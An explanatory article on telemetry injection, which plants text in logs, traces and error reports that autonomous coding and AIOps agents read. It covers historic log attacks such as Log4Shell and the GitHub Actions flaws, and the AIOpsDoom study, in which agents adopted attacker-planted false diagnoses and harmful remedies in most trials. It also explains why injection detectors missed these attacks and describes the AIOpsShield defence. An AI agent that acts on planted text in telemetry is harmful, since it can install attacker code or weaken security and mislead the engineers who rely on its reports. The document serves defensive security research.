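# Developer telemetry and logs as a channel for manipulating autonomous coding agents

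## What developer telemetry is and how coding agents came to read it

Developer telemetry is the logs, metrics and traces that running software emits so that people can see how it behaves. In everyday use, the term also covers crash reports. Engineers have long read these records after something goes wrong, and coding agents now read them too. A coding agent is a language model that reads files and tool results, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. Companies increasingly use these agents to find the causes of faults in live systems and write the fixes.

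Telemetry creates a security problem because people outside the company can influence what it contains. Software writes the records, but it includes text from other sources, such as the address a visitor typed, the name a customer chose, or a warning from a third-party library. An outsider who gets text into a log may therefore get it read by a coding agent that has permission to run commands.

### The records themselves

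Take an invented theatre that sells tickets online. Its booking program keeps a log, a running list of dated lines about single events:

`2026-11-03 19:02:11 WARN booking: seat C14 already sold`

A metric is a number that the system measures again and again, so that engineers can plot it:

`bookings_per_minute 42`

A trace follows one request through the parts of the system and times each step:

`book_seat 840 ms: check_seat 35 ms, charge_card 790 ms`

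Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its own network through a product called Workers, offers traces of this kind. According to Cloudflare's *Workers automatic tracing, now in open beta* (2025), the traces include timing and metadata for every operation a program performs. Customers can also export the traces and the matching logs to other companies' tools, so text that enters one system often ends up in several.

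An error report is a record of a crash or fault, which an application sends to a tracking service such as Sentry:

`TypeError: cannot read "price", booking.js line 88, Chrome on Android, 31 users`

Its core is the stack trace, the list of function calls under way at the moment of failure. The rest is context, which can be extensive. Sentry's *Your agent can't fix what it can't see* lists the request payload (the data the user's device sent), the environment, and "breadcrumbs" (the events that led up to the failure).

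Continuous integration, or CI, is automation that builds and tests code whenever it changes. It prints output as it runs:

`FAIL refund.test.js: expected 12.50, received 0`

This comes from building software rather than running it for customers, but it belongs with the rest because agents read it in the same way and for the same purpose.

### How an agent takes in what it reads

An agent works in a loop. The model receives text containing standing instructions from the product's maker, the developer's request and perhaps a few files. It then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model rereads all the text and writes its next step. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026), a paper about an agent that investigates break-ins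 to cloud accounts, traces this pattern to a design called ReAct, which alternates reasoning, tool calls and observations of the results.

So the tool's result enters the same stream of text as the instructions. Products mark where a result begins and ends, and developers train models to treat the marked text as material to work on rather than as instructions. Training makes this behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A strict boundary between the two would be hard to define, because a good agent routinely takes direction from tool output, as when a compiler prints "missing semicolon on line 12" and the agent should add one.

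Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Without ever talking to the model, an attacker places text where the model will read it as data, and the model treats it as an instruction. Placing such text in logs, traces or error reports is called telemetry injection. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that cloud providers record several values exactly as the client supplies them, such as the names of stored files and the user-agent string that identifies a browser or program. They conclude that any system that copies log fields into a model's prompt creates a channel for indirect prompt injection, with the same structure as planting text in a document that a model will later retrieve. Their argument is based on the design of such systems, and they say that their own prototype lacks the defence it calls for.

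Coding agents can read telemetry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for fetching data from outside services and acting on those services. A service provides an MCP server, which offers tools that return text when the agent calls them. Sentry runs such a server. Once a developer connects an agent to it and logs in through OAuth, a common way of granting a program limited access to an account, the agent can look up issues, events and traces on its own. The login identifies who is making the request but doesn't verify who wrote the text that comes back.

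### One user name, from form to agent

Suppose a customer of the theatre opens an account and types "Please Ring Twice" into the name field. The ticket printer later fails because the field contains three words instead of a first name and a surname.

The origin of those words is clearest when the form arrives. They are in a field called "name", inside a request from a stranger's browser, and any competent program treats them as untrusted input.

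Then the printing code builds its error message:

`TicketError: expected first name and surname, got Please Ring Twice`

The theatre's programmer wrote the first part of that line months ago, and the customer wrote the end. Once the program joins them into a single string, the outside origin of the customer's text is no longer visible. Quotation marks around the name would help a human reader guess, but they would just be more characters in the string, not a record of who typed what.

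Storing the message makes the problem slightly worse. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, a log entry for an exception on its platform keeps the exception's name, message and stack, and a newer structured format puts each in a separate field. This is useful to engineers, but the whole message is still one field, so the customer's three words remain mixed with the programmer's. The entry also includes a time and a severity level. Both are accurate and describe the program that wrote the line, which makes the line look more official.

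Traces can preserve more structure. In a code example in Cloudflare's *Changelog*, a program attaches the user's identifier and subscription plan to a trace as named attributes. A value stored separately like this could at least carry a label showing where it came from. But the same example also records an exception on the trace, and an exception's message is normally included as a single block of text.

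Finally, a developer asks the agent to fix the ticket printer. The agent fetches the issue over MCP, and the message enters its context near the developer's own request. The message is now labeled only as coming from the monitoring service, which the developer connected on purpose and has good reason to trust. Sentry also supplies the request payload, so an agent could in principle find the three words there and infer that a customer had typed them, but it would have to think of checking.

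"Please Ring Twice" is harmless, and a coding agent cannot carry it out. But it is still grammatically an instruction, and it reached the agent looking like output from the theatre's own software.

Manivannan and Alharthi propose dividing log evidence into fields that the provider derives itself and fields that the client supplies. This is fairly easy for the name of a stored file, which has its own field. But an error message can combine text from both sources, so someone would have to make the distinction before the program joins the parts.

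### Who can write to each channel

Attackers wrote to logs long before agents read them, and an outsider's access still depends on the channel. For each channel, the group given here is the broadest that can normally insert its own text.

| Channel | Text that comes from outside | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web server access log | Requested address, user-agent string | Anyone on the internet |
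| Error reports from browsers and phone apps | Message, stack trace, surrounding context | Anyone on the internet, where the ingest key is public |
| Issue tracker of a public project | Title, description, comments | Anyone who opens a free account |
| Cloud storage log | File names, user-agent string | Anyone who can send the store a request |
| Application log | Names, search terms and form entries that messages repeat | Any user |
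| Traces | Attributes that the program copies from user data | Any user |
| CI output for a proposed change | Test names, anything the new code prints | Any contributor |
| CI output from installing and building packages | Warnings and notices | A dependency's author |
| Metrics | Little beyond numbers, unless labels copy user data | Usually staff only |
| Deployment records and alert rules | None in the normal case | Staff only |

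An application uses an ingest key to send events, such as error reports, to a monitoring service. Sentry calls its version a DSN. Applications on customers' own devices need the key to report crashes, so it is often public by design. The key allows data to be sent but doesn't show that the data is genuine. Researchers later relied on this to send forged reports to Sentry.

A dependency is a package of other people's code that a project builds on. Its author can put a line into a company's build output even without having an account with the company or knowing that it exists.

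An agent investigating a fault gathers evidence from several sources at once. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, lists monitoring systems, log stores, tracing systems, configuration repositories, build pipelines and ticketing systems among the tools these agents use. The agent reads text from the most open of these alongside text that only staff can write, so its exposure depends more on its most open source than on the average one.

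### Products that send telemetry to agents

Coding agents can receive telemetry without any carelessness by developers, because vendors sell the connection as a feature. On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare announced error monitoring, built into Workers, that groups production failures. According to Cloudflare's *Detect and send production issues straight to your agent* (2026), it sends stack traces, logs, traces and application context directly to a coding agent, which can investigate further and open a pull request (a proposed code change for others to review).

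Two weeks later, Cloudflare made it possible for an agent to start investigating a fault without being asked. *Cloudflare wakes an agent with its first MCP event* (2026) reports a changelog entry of 13 October under which Cloudflare sends the agent's software a signed message when a fault first appears or recurs. The signature lets the receiver check that the message came from Cloudflare, but it would also cover any customer's words inside the message. Such event messages are too new to be in the MCP specification, although Cloudflare's *Changelog* shows that its servers support the version dated 28 July 2026.

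Other companies sell similar products that differ in what starts the agent. In the product from Datadog, a monitoring company, an engineer looking at an error selects "Fix with Bits". The agent reads the stack trace, related traces and nearby logs, writes a change with tests, works through any CI failures and opens a pull request within minutes. LogRocket's *AI Coding Agents* documents three options: the developer opens the issue in a coding tool on their own machine, clicks to send it to an agent in the cloud, or switches on automatic dispatch, which launches an agent whenever LogRocket's software detects a new severe issue. Cloudflare also applies agents to bug reports for Astro, a framework for building websites. InfoQ (2026) reports that separate agents reproduce, diagnose and fix each problem and pass on their findings in a shared file.

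Steering agents through tool output has become ordinary. Cloudflare's *AI agents can debug Workers with local tracing* (2026) describes a small example. When the company's local development tools detect that an agent is running them, they print a hint in the terminal that points the agent to the traces and logs on that machine. The hint is legitimate and helpful, but it is also program output written so that a model will act on it.

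There is a strong case for letting coding agents read telemetry, which Sentry illustrates with a worked example. A shop's checkout times out after 30 seconds, with 1,832 recorded events affecting 340 users. An agent that saw only that error would probably add a retry or lengthen the timeout, and neither would help. The trace leads through the payment service to a stock check in a third system, where a recent database change removed an index and slowed the query from about 200 milliseconds to 28 seconds, so the fix belongs in code that the error message doesn't mention. Cutting agents off from telemetry would protect them from manipulation through it, but would leave them guessing at the causes of errors. Sentry has set up its own agent, Seer, on projects including its core product, documentation and MCP server.

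Sentry advises against building a system that repairs and deploys its own code without human involvement. In the workflow it recommends, the agent opens a draft pull request that a person reviews and merges. A complete run of Sentry's automatic fixer takes about six minutes. The share of the resulting pull requests that people merge rose from 41% to 46% over six months, so reviewers are evidently not approving everything.

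But a person sees the draft only after the agent has read the error report, edited files and run the test suite. The review protects the code base, but by then any command the agent ran has already had its effect, on a machine that may well hold passwords and access keys.

Narrower permissions help with part of this. Cloudflare now offers a role that lets a debugging agent see settings, metrics, logs and traces, but not see code or change anything. An agent with only that role can diagnose a fault, but someone else has to repair it.

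The distinction between diagnosis and repair also appears in research on AIOps agents, which use telemetry to diagnose incidents in running systems and to propose or apply fixes. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence as systems move towards changing configurations and executing actions themselves.

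## Attacks through logs and build output before agents read them

Before coding agents existed, attackers used false log entries to mislead the people who read them, crafted entries to take control of the programs that read them, and logs visible to outsiders to carry secrets out of a system. Engineers have fixed most of the software in the cases below, but only some of those fixes would also protect an agent.

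### Log as deception

Log forging means getting false entries into a log. The usual cause, described in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-117*, is a program that builds log messages from outside input without neutralizing characters that have a special meaning in the log, such as line breaks. Most logs give each event its own line, so a line break in the input ends the real entry early, and the text after it looks like a new entry.

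Suppose the theatre's booking form asks how many seats a customer wants. If a customer types a word instead of a number, the program accurately logs that it couldn't read the word. But if the input also contains a line break followed by text formatted like a log entry, the log will show a second event that never happened.

GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* lists a 2020 log injection flaw in generator-jhipster-kotlin, a tool that writes the starting code for web applications. Version 1.6.0 of the tool passed the flaw into applications that used one of two common login methods. These applications logged every invalid attempt to reset a password, including the email address the visitor had typed. The reset function was public, so anyone who could reach the site could forge entries in its log.

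"The night the log was forged", an old anecdote in MITRE's references, shows how forged log entries can mislead their readers. A Unix administrator who had gone back to college disliked another student and framed them by sending false messages to the operators' console, which accepted text from any user. The administrator sat in a corner of the room and first sent lines reporting that the student was trying and failing to run the command that gives a user full control of the machine. This worried the operators, who had restricted that command. When the console then reported that the student had succeeded, the operators pulled the plug on the computer, and the college's system administrator shouted at the innocent student for half an hour.

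That forger needed no special characters, only a channel that anyone could write to and readers who already feared what the lines described. According to MITRE, an attacker can also hide an intrusion by skewing the statistics that staff draw from a log, implicate someone else, or corrupt the file's format so that automatic tools can no longer process it.

Automatic tools can also act on forged log entries. Administrators have long used a program called fail2ban, which watches logs for repeated failed logins and blocks the network address they came from. The log company Loggly pointed out that on a typical Unix system, any program can send log messages under any other program's name. Someone with an ordinary account and no authority to block anyone could therefore log fake failed logins from an address of their choice, and fail2ban would block that address without anyone reviewing the entries.

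The standard defence against forged entries is to accept only input that fits a strict specification and to encode special characters before writing them, so that a line break appears as visible text instead of starting a new line. MITRE rates automatic code analysis as highly effective at finding places where a program fails to do this. The defence works because the list of special characters is short and known in advance. It protects the structure of the log but not the truth of its contents, so a well-written program will still record a false statement that a customer types into a form.

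### Log as a way into the reader

Log4j is a free Java logging library that developers had built into thousands of other software packages by 2021. In December of that year, the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, CVE-2021-44228, commonly called Log4Shell. An attacker who could get suitable text into a log message could make Log4j fetch and run their code. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents.

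The cause was a convenience feature proposed in July 2013, when a member of the open-source community asked Log4j to support lookups through JNDI, a standard way for Java programs to find data and objects by name, and supplied the code. The volunteers who ran Log4j reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July. A lookup replaces a short expression with a value fetched from somewhere else, which is useful in an administrator's settings file. But Log4j also carried out lookups that it found inside the messages it was recording. An attacker could point such a lookup at their own server, which could send back code for the victim's machine to run.

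So anyone whose text an application might log could write to this channel, which for a public website means anyone on the internet. The attack was simple and needed neither an account nor a mistake by a user. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack, and Apache brought its release forward to the next day. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after publication. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second. Security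 researchers were scanning too, and defenders found it hard to tell them from attackers, so these figures are a better measure of interest in the flaw than of the harm it caused.

The developers' first proposed change stopped Log4j from processing lookups in messages by default. A second restricted the connections that JNDI could make. Researchers then searched the rest of the library and found more faults, which led to three further releases before the end of December. Some engineers who couldn't upgrade at once deleted the file that contained the lookup code, which Log4j didn't need for writing logs.

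Installing the fix was much harder than writing it. Apache had no list of the programs that used Log4j, which was often several layers deep inside other products, and many organizations didn't know where they had it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board spoke with groups representing organizations that kept software bills of materials, which list a program's components. None reported using the lists to find vulnerable copies.

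The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The Board was cautious about this finding because no authoritative source tracks exploitation and many organizations don't collect the information. One security company investigated several ransomware cases in early 2022 that began with Log4j. The Board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

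Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would not have caught the problem. The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have caught it. The volunteers didn't have the resources for such a review.

### Build output as a command channel

A year earlier, GitHub had dealt with a similar fault in build output. GitHub hosts each software project in its own repository, and its CI service is called GitHub Actions. A project's workflow lists the steps of a build, and a program called the runner carries them out. Many steps use actions, ready-made components that other people publish.

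In GitHub's original design, steps passed information to one another by printing it. The runner checked every line of output and executed any line in a certain format as a command. One such command set an environment variable, a named setting that later steps would read. NVD's *CVE-2020-15228 Detail* explains that the functions for setting variables in GitHub's own toolkit worked by printing a line in this format. Developers could therefore use the mechanism without noticing.

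In *GitHub Widespread Injection*, a report from Google's Project Zero security team, Wilhelm (2020) explained that workflows often print text written by outsiders, and that the runner could not distinguish a command the workflow's author intended from the same characters in an outsider's text. For example, a workflow for Microsoft's code editor VS Code copied newly opened issues into other repositories and printed each issue's title. Anyone with a free account could open an issue, and the runner would search its title for commands. Wilhelm reported that, in most cases, control over the environment variables was enough to run code in a later step.

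After looking through popular repositories, Wilhelm judged that almost any project with moderately complex workflows was vulnerable. Even an action maintained by GitHub printed issue titles, although Wilhelm could exploit it only in workflows with a later step. These were a researcher's tests of a design flaw and don't show how often attackers had used it.

Wilhelm called the design "fundamentally insecure" and advised against fixing the vulnerable actions one by one, since their developers could hardly guarantee that no malicious text would reach the output. He thought it better in the long term to move the commands into a separate channel, even though this would break a lot of existing code.

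GitHub did roughly that. On 1 October 2020, it announced special files for changing environment variables and the path, the list of places where the system looks for programs (GitHub, 2020). A step now writes these changes to a file, which the runner reads separately from the printed output. To avoid breaking builds all at once, GitHub left the two old commands working for a time with a warning, monitored their use, and planned to disable them. According to TechRadar's *Google spills beans on severe Github security flaw*, GitHub also accepted an extra 14 days before Project Zero published the details on 2 November.

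The notice included a stopgap for workflows that had to print untrusted text. Such a workflow could tell the runner to stop processing commands until a random token appeared, then print the text, then print the token. An outsider who couldn't guess the token couldn't switch command processing back on. This protection depends on the runner being a conventional program that follows the rule every time.

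### Log as a way out

In March 2025 attackers used build logs to extract secrets from other people's projects. They used tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a proposed change modifies. According to GitHub's advisory, *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), over 23,000 repositories were exposed to the attack.

The attackers already held a stolen token that let them change the action's code. They added a malicious commit (a saved change) and disguised it as the work of a bot that the project used for routine updates. They then moved the project's version tags, the labels by which most users refer to a release, so that workflows using the old version numbers ran the attackers' code. Gil, Hahami and colleagues found in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* that this code searched the memory of the machine running the build and printed the credentials it found into the workflow's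 log, which is public if the repository is public.

Gil and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced the stolen token back through a chain of other projects. The attackers started in November 2024 with SpotBugs, a tool that looks for mistakes in code, then moved to reviewdog, a group of code-review tools. One of tj-actions' builds used a reviewdog component, and the token leaked when that build ran. The attackers apparently targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase first. They failed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages in its name, and seem to have launched the wider attack afterwards.

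The figure of 23,000 led to some exaggeration. SC Media, for instance, wrote that more than 23,000 repositories had had their secrets leaked. The security company Endor Labs checked, and Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives its results:

| Endor Labs' count | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Referred to the action | 5,416 |
| Ran the affected workflow during the attack | 614 |
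| Leaked secrets into their logs | 218 |

That is about 1% of the widely quoted 23,000 repositories, and roughly a third of those that ran the workflow around the time of the attack. Some of the others had run it before the attackers moved the tags, and some had pinned the action to an exact commit, so the moved tags didn't affect them. SecurityWeek adds that most of the leaked secrets were short-lived tokens that expire when the workflow run ends. Another security company, GitGuardian, counted workflows rather than repositories and found a similar pattern. Of the 1,104 workflows that ran during the attack, 276 showed signs of exploitation.

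The number was small partly because the response was quick. According to the BeyondMachines timeline, the security company StepSecurity noticed unusual behaviour on the afternoon of 14 March, Universal Time. GitHub took the action down 22 hours later and restored a clean copy that evening. The maintainers revoked the stolen token, adopted stronger login protection and cut back their accounts' permissions. On 18 March the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), which pointed users to the repaired version, 46.0.1, and noted that CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Anyone whose log had exposed a long-lived credential also had to find and replace it, because updating didn't undo the leak.

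Attackers have since used the same trick with version tags against trivy-action, which scans projects for known vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that they redirected 76 of the 77 release tags to code that stole credentials.

### Why these repairs are harder to apply to an agent

In all these cases, recorded text let its writer do something they should not have been able to do. A student with a grudge could make an accusation that appeared to come from the computer. A stranger's search term could make a company's server download code, and an issue's title could change a build's settings. The tj-actions case fits this pattern less well because the attackers' code was already running inside the build, but the public log still let a component whose job was to list changed files publish its users' credentials.

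The repairs to Log4j and GitHub Actions worked well because neither program needed the dangerous feature for its main task. A logging library can record messages without looking anything up, and a runner can display build output without searching it for commands. Developers removed or relocated the feature, and the products remained useful.

A coding agent reads logs to work out what they mean and what to do about them. If the theatre's log contains the line "seat C14 already sold", the agent should understand the sentence, connect it with the fault and change the booking code. An attacker would exploit the same ability that the agent needs for debugging, so developers can't remove it. There is also no equivalent of the file that engineers deleted from Log4j. A reviewer in 2013 could have pointed to the code that performed lookups, but a language model's tendency to follow instructions is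 spread through the whole model and is most of what its makers trained it for.

Encoding special characters doesn't solve the problem either, since a well-formed log entry can contain bad advice in plain English without any of them. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues note that older log injection attacks often relied on breaking a log's format, whereas their telemetry injection against agents leaves it intact. They conclude that strict formatting and conventional input cleaning are ineffective against their attack.

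GitHub's separate channel is a more promising model, and the markers that agent products put around tool results partly imitate it. But GitHub's runner doesn't need to accept commands from printed output once steps can write them to a file, whereas an agent still has to base some of its actions on what its tools print. The runner's code also enforces its boundary every time, which a model's training can't guarantee.

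Developers can more easily restrict what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with a read-only role such as Cloudflare's resembles Log4j without lookups, in that a hostile entry may still reach it but can't make it do much. But the oldest of these attacks, the false entry, still works. It can fool a read-only agent into writing a wrong diagnosis, and an engineer who trusts the diagnosis may then do by hand what the attacker wanted.

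## False explanations planted in telemetry: the AIOpsDoom study

In August 2025 Pasquini and colleagues published tests of how easily an outsider could plant a wrong diagnosis in AIOps agents, which diagnose and repair running systems. Their automated attack, AIOpsDoom, got the agents to adopt a false explanation and a harmful remedy in 90% of trials. They also designed a defence, AIOpsShield, which stopped every attack when they reran the trials.

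Pasquini and colleagues, who presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describe it as the "first security analysis" of AIOps. Earlier researchers had tampered with telemetry to mislead automated network defences, but they assumed the attacker had already broken in and gained high privileges. The attacker in this study has only the access that any visitor has.

Lead author Dario Pasquini told CyberWire (*Attack of the automated ops*, 2025) that the team chose to target AIOps agents because they often have an administrator's powers and can install software or reroute a network, whereas a manipulated personal assistant may leak information. He said that none of the papers and blog posts the team had read about AIOps agents considered that telemetry might contain untrusted input.

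### What the outsider needs

The attack has few requirements. The target company must use an AIOps agent and have something the public can reach, such as a website, and at least one of its logs, metrics or traces must include information that visitors send. Most websites would meet the last condition, since telemetry that recorded nothing from visitors' requests would be of little use for diagnosis.

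The attacker can't edit the company's records or change what its programs log. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini list several things the attacker doesn't need to know, including which AIOps product and language model the company uses and which outside inputs reach the telemetry. The attacker also doesn't know whether the agent applies its own fixes or passes them to an engineer, so the planted remedy has to look like something an engineer would approve.

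An attacker's text gets into telemetry through errors, because the record of a failure often includes the input that caused it. AIOpsDoom explores a site as a visitor would, notes where it accepts input, and sends faulty requests containing the attacker's text. It can't tell from outside which requests will be recorded, so it tries many. In the main trials, 100 requests produced on average about 75 telemetry entries containing the planted text in one test application, 22 in another, and between five and six in the third.

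The errors can also start the agent, because some AIOps agents run when an alert fires, and a burst of failed requests may be enough to trigger an alert. In that case, the attacker causes the incident and also plants the false explanation for it.

### A shortcut supplied by the attacker

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot could tip the dust back onto the floor and collect it again, scoring well without leaving the house any cleaner. That kind of shortcut exists because the designers defined the reward badly, whereas in the adversarial version an attacker creates it on purpose.

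For an AIOps agent, the shortcut is a plausible but false cause for the incident, with a remedy that seems to follow from it. The agent's job is to find a cause and a remedy, so it can take both from the log without abandoning its task or disobeying anyone. It then submits the attacker's explanation as its own diagnosis, in a report that appears to do what the company asked.

The log entry is not forged. The program received a bad request and recorded it accurately, but the text the visitor sent contains a falsehood.

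In the extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues print an agent's notes from before and after it read a planted log entry. Beforehand, the agent noted that the metrics showed nothing clearly wrong and decided to look at the web server's log. Afterwards, it treated the planted claim as the result of its own investigation, writing that it had identified the root cause and should submit the findings next.

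The name "reward-hacking" is partly an analogy, because nobody rewards the agent during an incident. The trials show that agents often took the shortcut, but they don't establish why. Pasquini and colleagues attribute it to the agents' eagerness to solve the task. But the agents may simply have looked for an explanation in a source they had good reason to consult, and believed the one they found.

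### How the trials worked

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark proposed by Microsoft that imitates a real company's systems. It provided three applications: SocialNet, a social network built from more than twenty cooperating programs; AstronomyShop, an online shop; and HotelReservation, a booking system.

The AIOpsDoom study tested two agent frameworks, the programs that surround the model and run its tools. One followed the ReAct pattern, while the other, Flash, also supervises the agent's workflow and lets it draw on past failures. Each framework ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents had 35 steps in which they could read telemetry, run commands and submit a solution.

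The attacker wanted the system to apply one of three remedies. It could add a software package source that the attacker controlled, and might then install whatever code the attacker put there. It could roll a program back to an older version with known security flaws. Or it could weaken a setting, for instance by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two frameworks, two models and three remedies. They ran each combination five times, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the application on fresh virtual machines for each trial.

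A third OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand, about 10% of them, and found no mistakes. This is reassuring, but a judge with a 10% error rate could still pass 20 checks by chance.

A match meant that the agent had submitted the harmful remedy, whether or not anyone carried it out. Some submissions were also hedged. One example in the extended version recommends either the unencrypted connection or a proper repair of the encrypted one, and another advises testing the change outside the live system first. A careful engineer might have followed either recommendation without harm.

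The applications also had no real fault. The attacker's bad requests were the only problem, so they were the only true explanation the agent could have found instead of the planted one. During a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the actual cause, and the trials don't show how often it would still accept the false explanation.

### What the agents did

The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials. The counts below are sums of the per-combination results in the extended version.

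| Trials | Attack succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| ReAct | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Older version of a program | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| New package source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Weaker setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |

One chart in the conference version shows 20 failures, 13 of them on HotelReservation, whereas the detailed results give 18 and 11. The chart's percentages for HotelReservation correspond to whole numbers of trials only if there were 13 failures, so this doesn't look like a simple misprint. The chart may come from a different batch of runs. Koetzle and Pasquini give another average, 89.2%. If the chart is right, the success rate falls to 89% overall and 78% on HotelReservation, which doesn't change the main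 finding.

HotelReservation was the hardest target because an outsider could get text only into its traces, and only as part of a web address. Web addresses encode spaces and many other characters, so the planted explanation arrived badly garbled. AstronomyShop produces a great deal of telemetry that outsiders can't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across the planted entry.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more capable models are safer, because GPT-4.1 was more likely to notice that the planted advice did not belong in a log. The detailed results support this only in part. On SocialNet and AstronomyShop together, the attack worked almost as often with GPT-4.1 (55 of 60 trials) as with GPT-4o (58 of 60). Most of the overall difference comes from HotelReservation, where the attack worked in 28 of 30 trials with GPT-4o and 21 of 30 with GPT-4.1, which resisted mainly when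 the planted text was garbled.

The attack didn't depend much on the alert either. The researchers had Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best, inspect the applications without any alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. When an alert about failed logins started the same agent on SocialNet, the attack succeeded in all ten trials.

These models are now old. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but kept them available to developers for the time being. The 90% figure therefore measures mid-2025 agents and is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on newer ones. The later LogJack tests compared how several models treat instructions in logs.

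### Why ordinary injection failed and detectors missed the attack

The team had begun with stock prompt injection phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions or pretend to have no rules. For a formal comparison, they collected ten of these from public sources, attached a harmful remedy to each, and delivered them the same way as before. They used the combination that had been easiest to attack and switched off the external filters available for GPT-4o.

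None of the stock phrases worked. In 53.6% of runs the agent recognized the text as malicious and often proposed sensible countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in 3.6% it ran out of steps. These percentages correspond to 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30. With so few runs, a true success rate of several percent could easily have produced no successes, but the difference from the main trials is still very large.

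The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false cause, because the stock phrases were conspicuous and also came without any explanation of the incident. The researchers don't report testing a remedy with neither a suspicious phrase nor a false cause, which would have shown how much the false cause itself contributed.

Koetzle and Pasquini tested three detectors for injected text, applying each to every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted explanations. DataSentinel, a research method, caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean telemetry. Koetzle and Pasquini argue that the detectors missed the planted text because it is too unlike the attacks used to train them, not because they are broken. A detector that has learned to recognize attempts to override a model finds little to flag in text that reads like an engineer's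 note.

Later studies also found weaknesses in injection detectors. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on 8,400 emails, some of which claimed an authorization the user had never given. The detector scored 0.59 at separating these from neutral emails, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), every detector missed whole classes of injection that differed from its training examples. One language model acting as a judge caught 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of injections related to the agent's task. A planted diagnosis probably belongs to the latter group.

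### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often made the attacker's false explanation more convincing. In one SocialNet trial, the planted text blamed the web server without giving its exact version. The agent looked up the version and included it in its diagnosis, so the report combined a false cause with a correct detail.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the agents were trying to put the incident in context, as a good diagnosis requires. An engineer would expect a report to name the affected program, its version and the evidence, and the agent has the tools to find all of these. If the agent has accepted a false cause, these details make its report more convincing.

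Suppose the theatre's agent reports that a particular version of the booking server is causing failed logins, and recommends going back to an older one. An engineer checks the version number and finds that it is right. The number appears nowhere on the public website, so an outsider seems unlikely to have influenced the report. But the engineer has verified only the version number, not that this version causes the failures.

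The agents' references to evidence could similarly mislead a reviewer. In an example from HotelReservation, the agent wrote that it had observed the server's incompatibility in the traces, but the attacker had planted the statement it found there. In the original record, the odd text appeared inside a web address, which might well make a reviewer suspicious, but someone who read only the agent's summary would not see that clue.

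The researchers expect the added details to help false diagnoses get past both human reviewers and language models that check an agent's work. They didn't test this on people, so the study doesn't show how many engineers would have approved the remedies. The possibility that reviewers might be fooled complicates Pasquini's own advice in the CyberWire interview to confine what agents can do and have a person confirm any high-stakes action. Confirmation gives the company a chance to stop a harmful change, but the person confirming it needs to see where the explanation came from.

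### AIOpsShield: replacing the outsider's text

AIOpsShield removes text written by outsiders before the agent can read it. It treats a convincing false explanation the same way as an ordinary user name, because it doesn't try to judge whether the text is malicious.

AIOpsShield first finds out which parts of the telemetry an outsider can influence. Before the agent goes into service, it runs AIOpsDoom's own tools against the application, with a harmless marker word in place of the planted explanation, and then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. An outsider could have written any field where the marker turns up. Security researchers call this taint analysis because it tracks where untrusted data ends up in a system.

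Next, a language model writes a template for each affected kind of log message. The template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, names each part, and marks the outsider's part as untrusted. The software checks the template against several versions of the message containing random characters. If the template fails, the model writes another. Records in a strict format, such as JSON, don't need this step because their fields are already separate.

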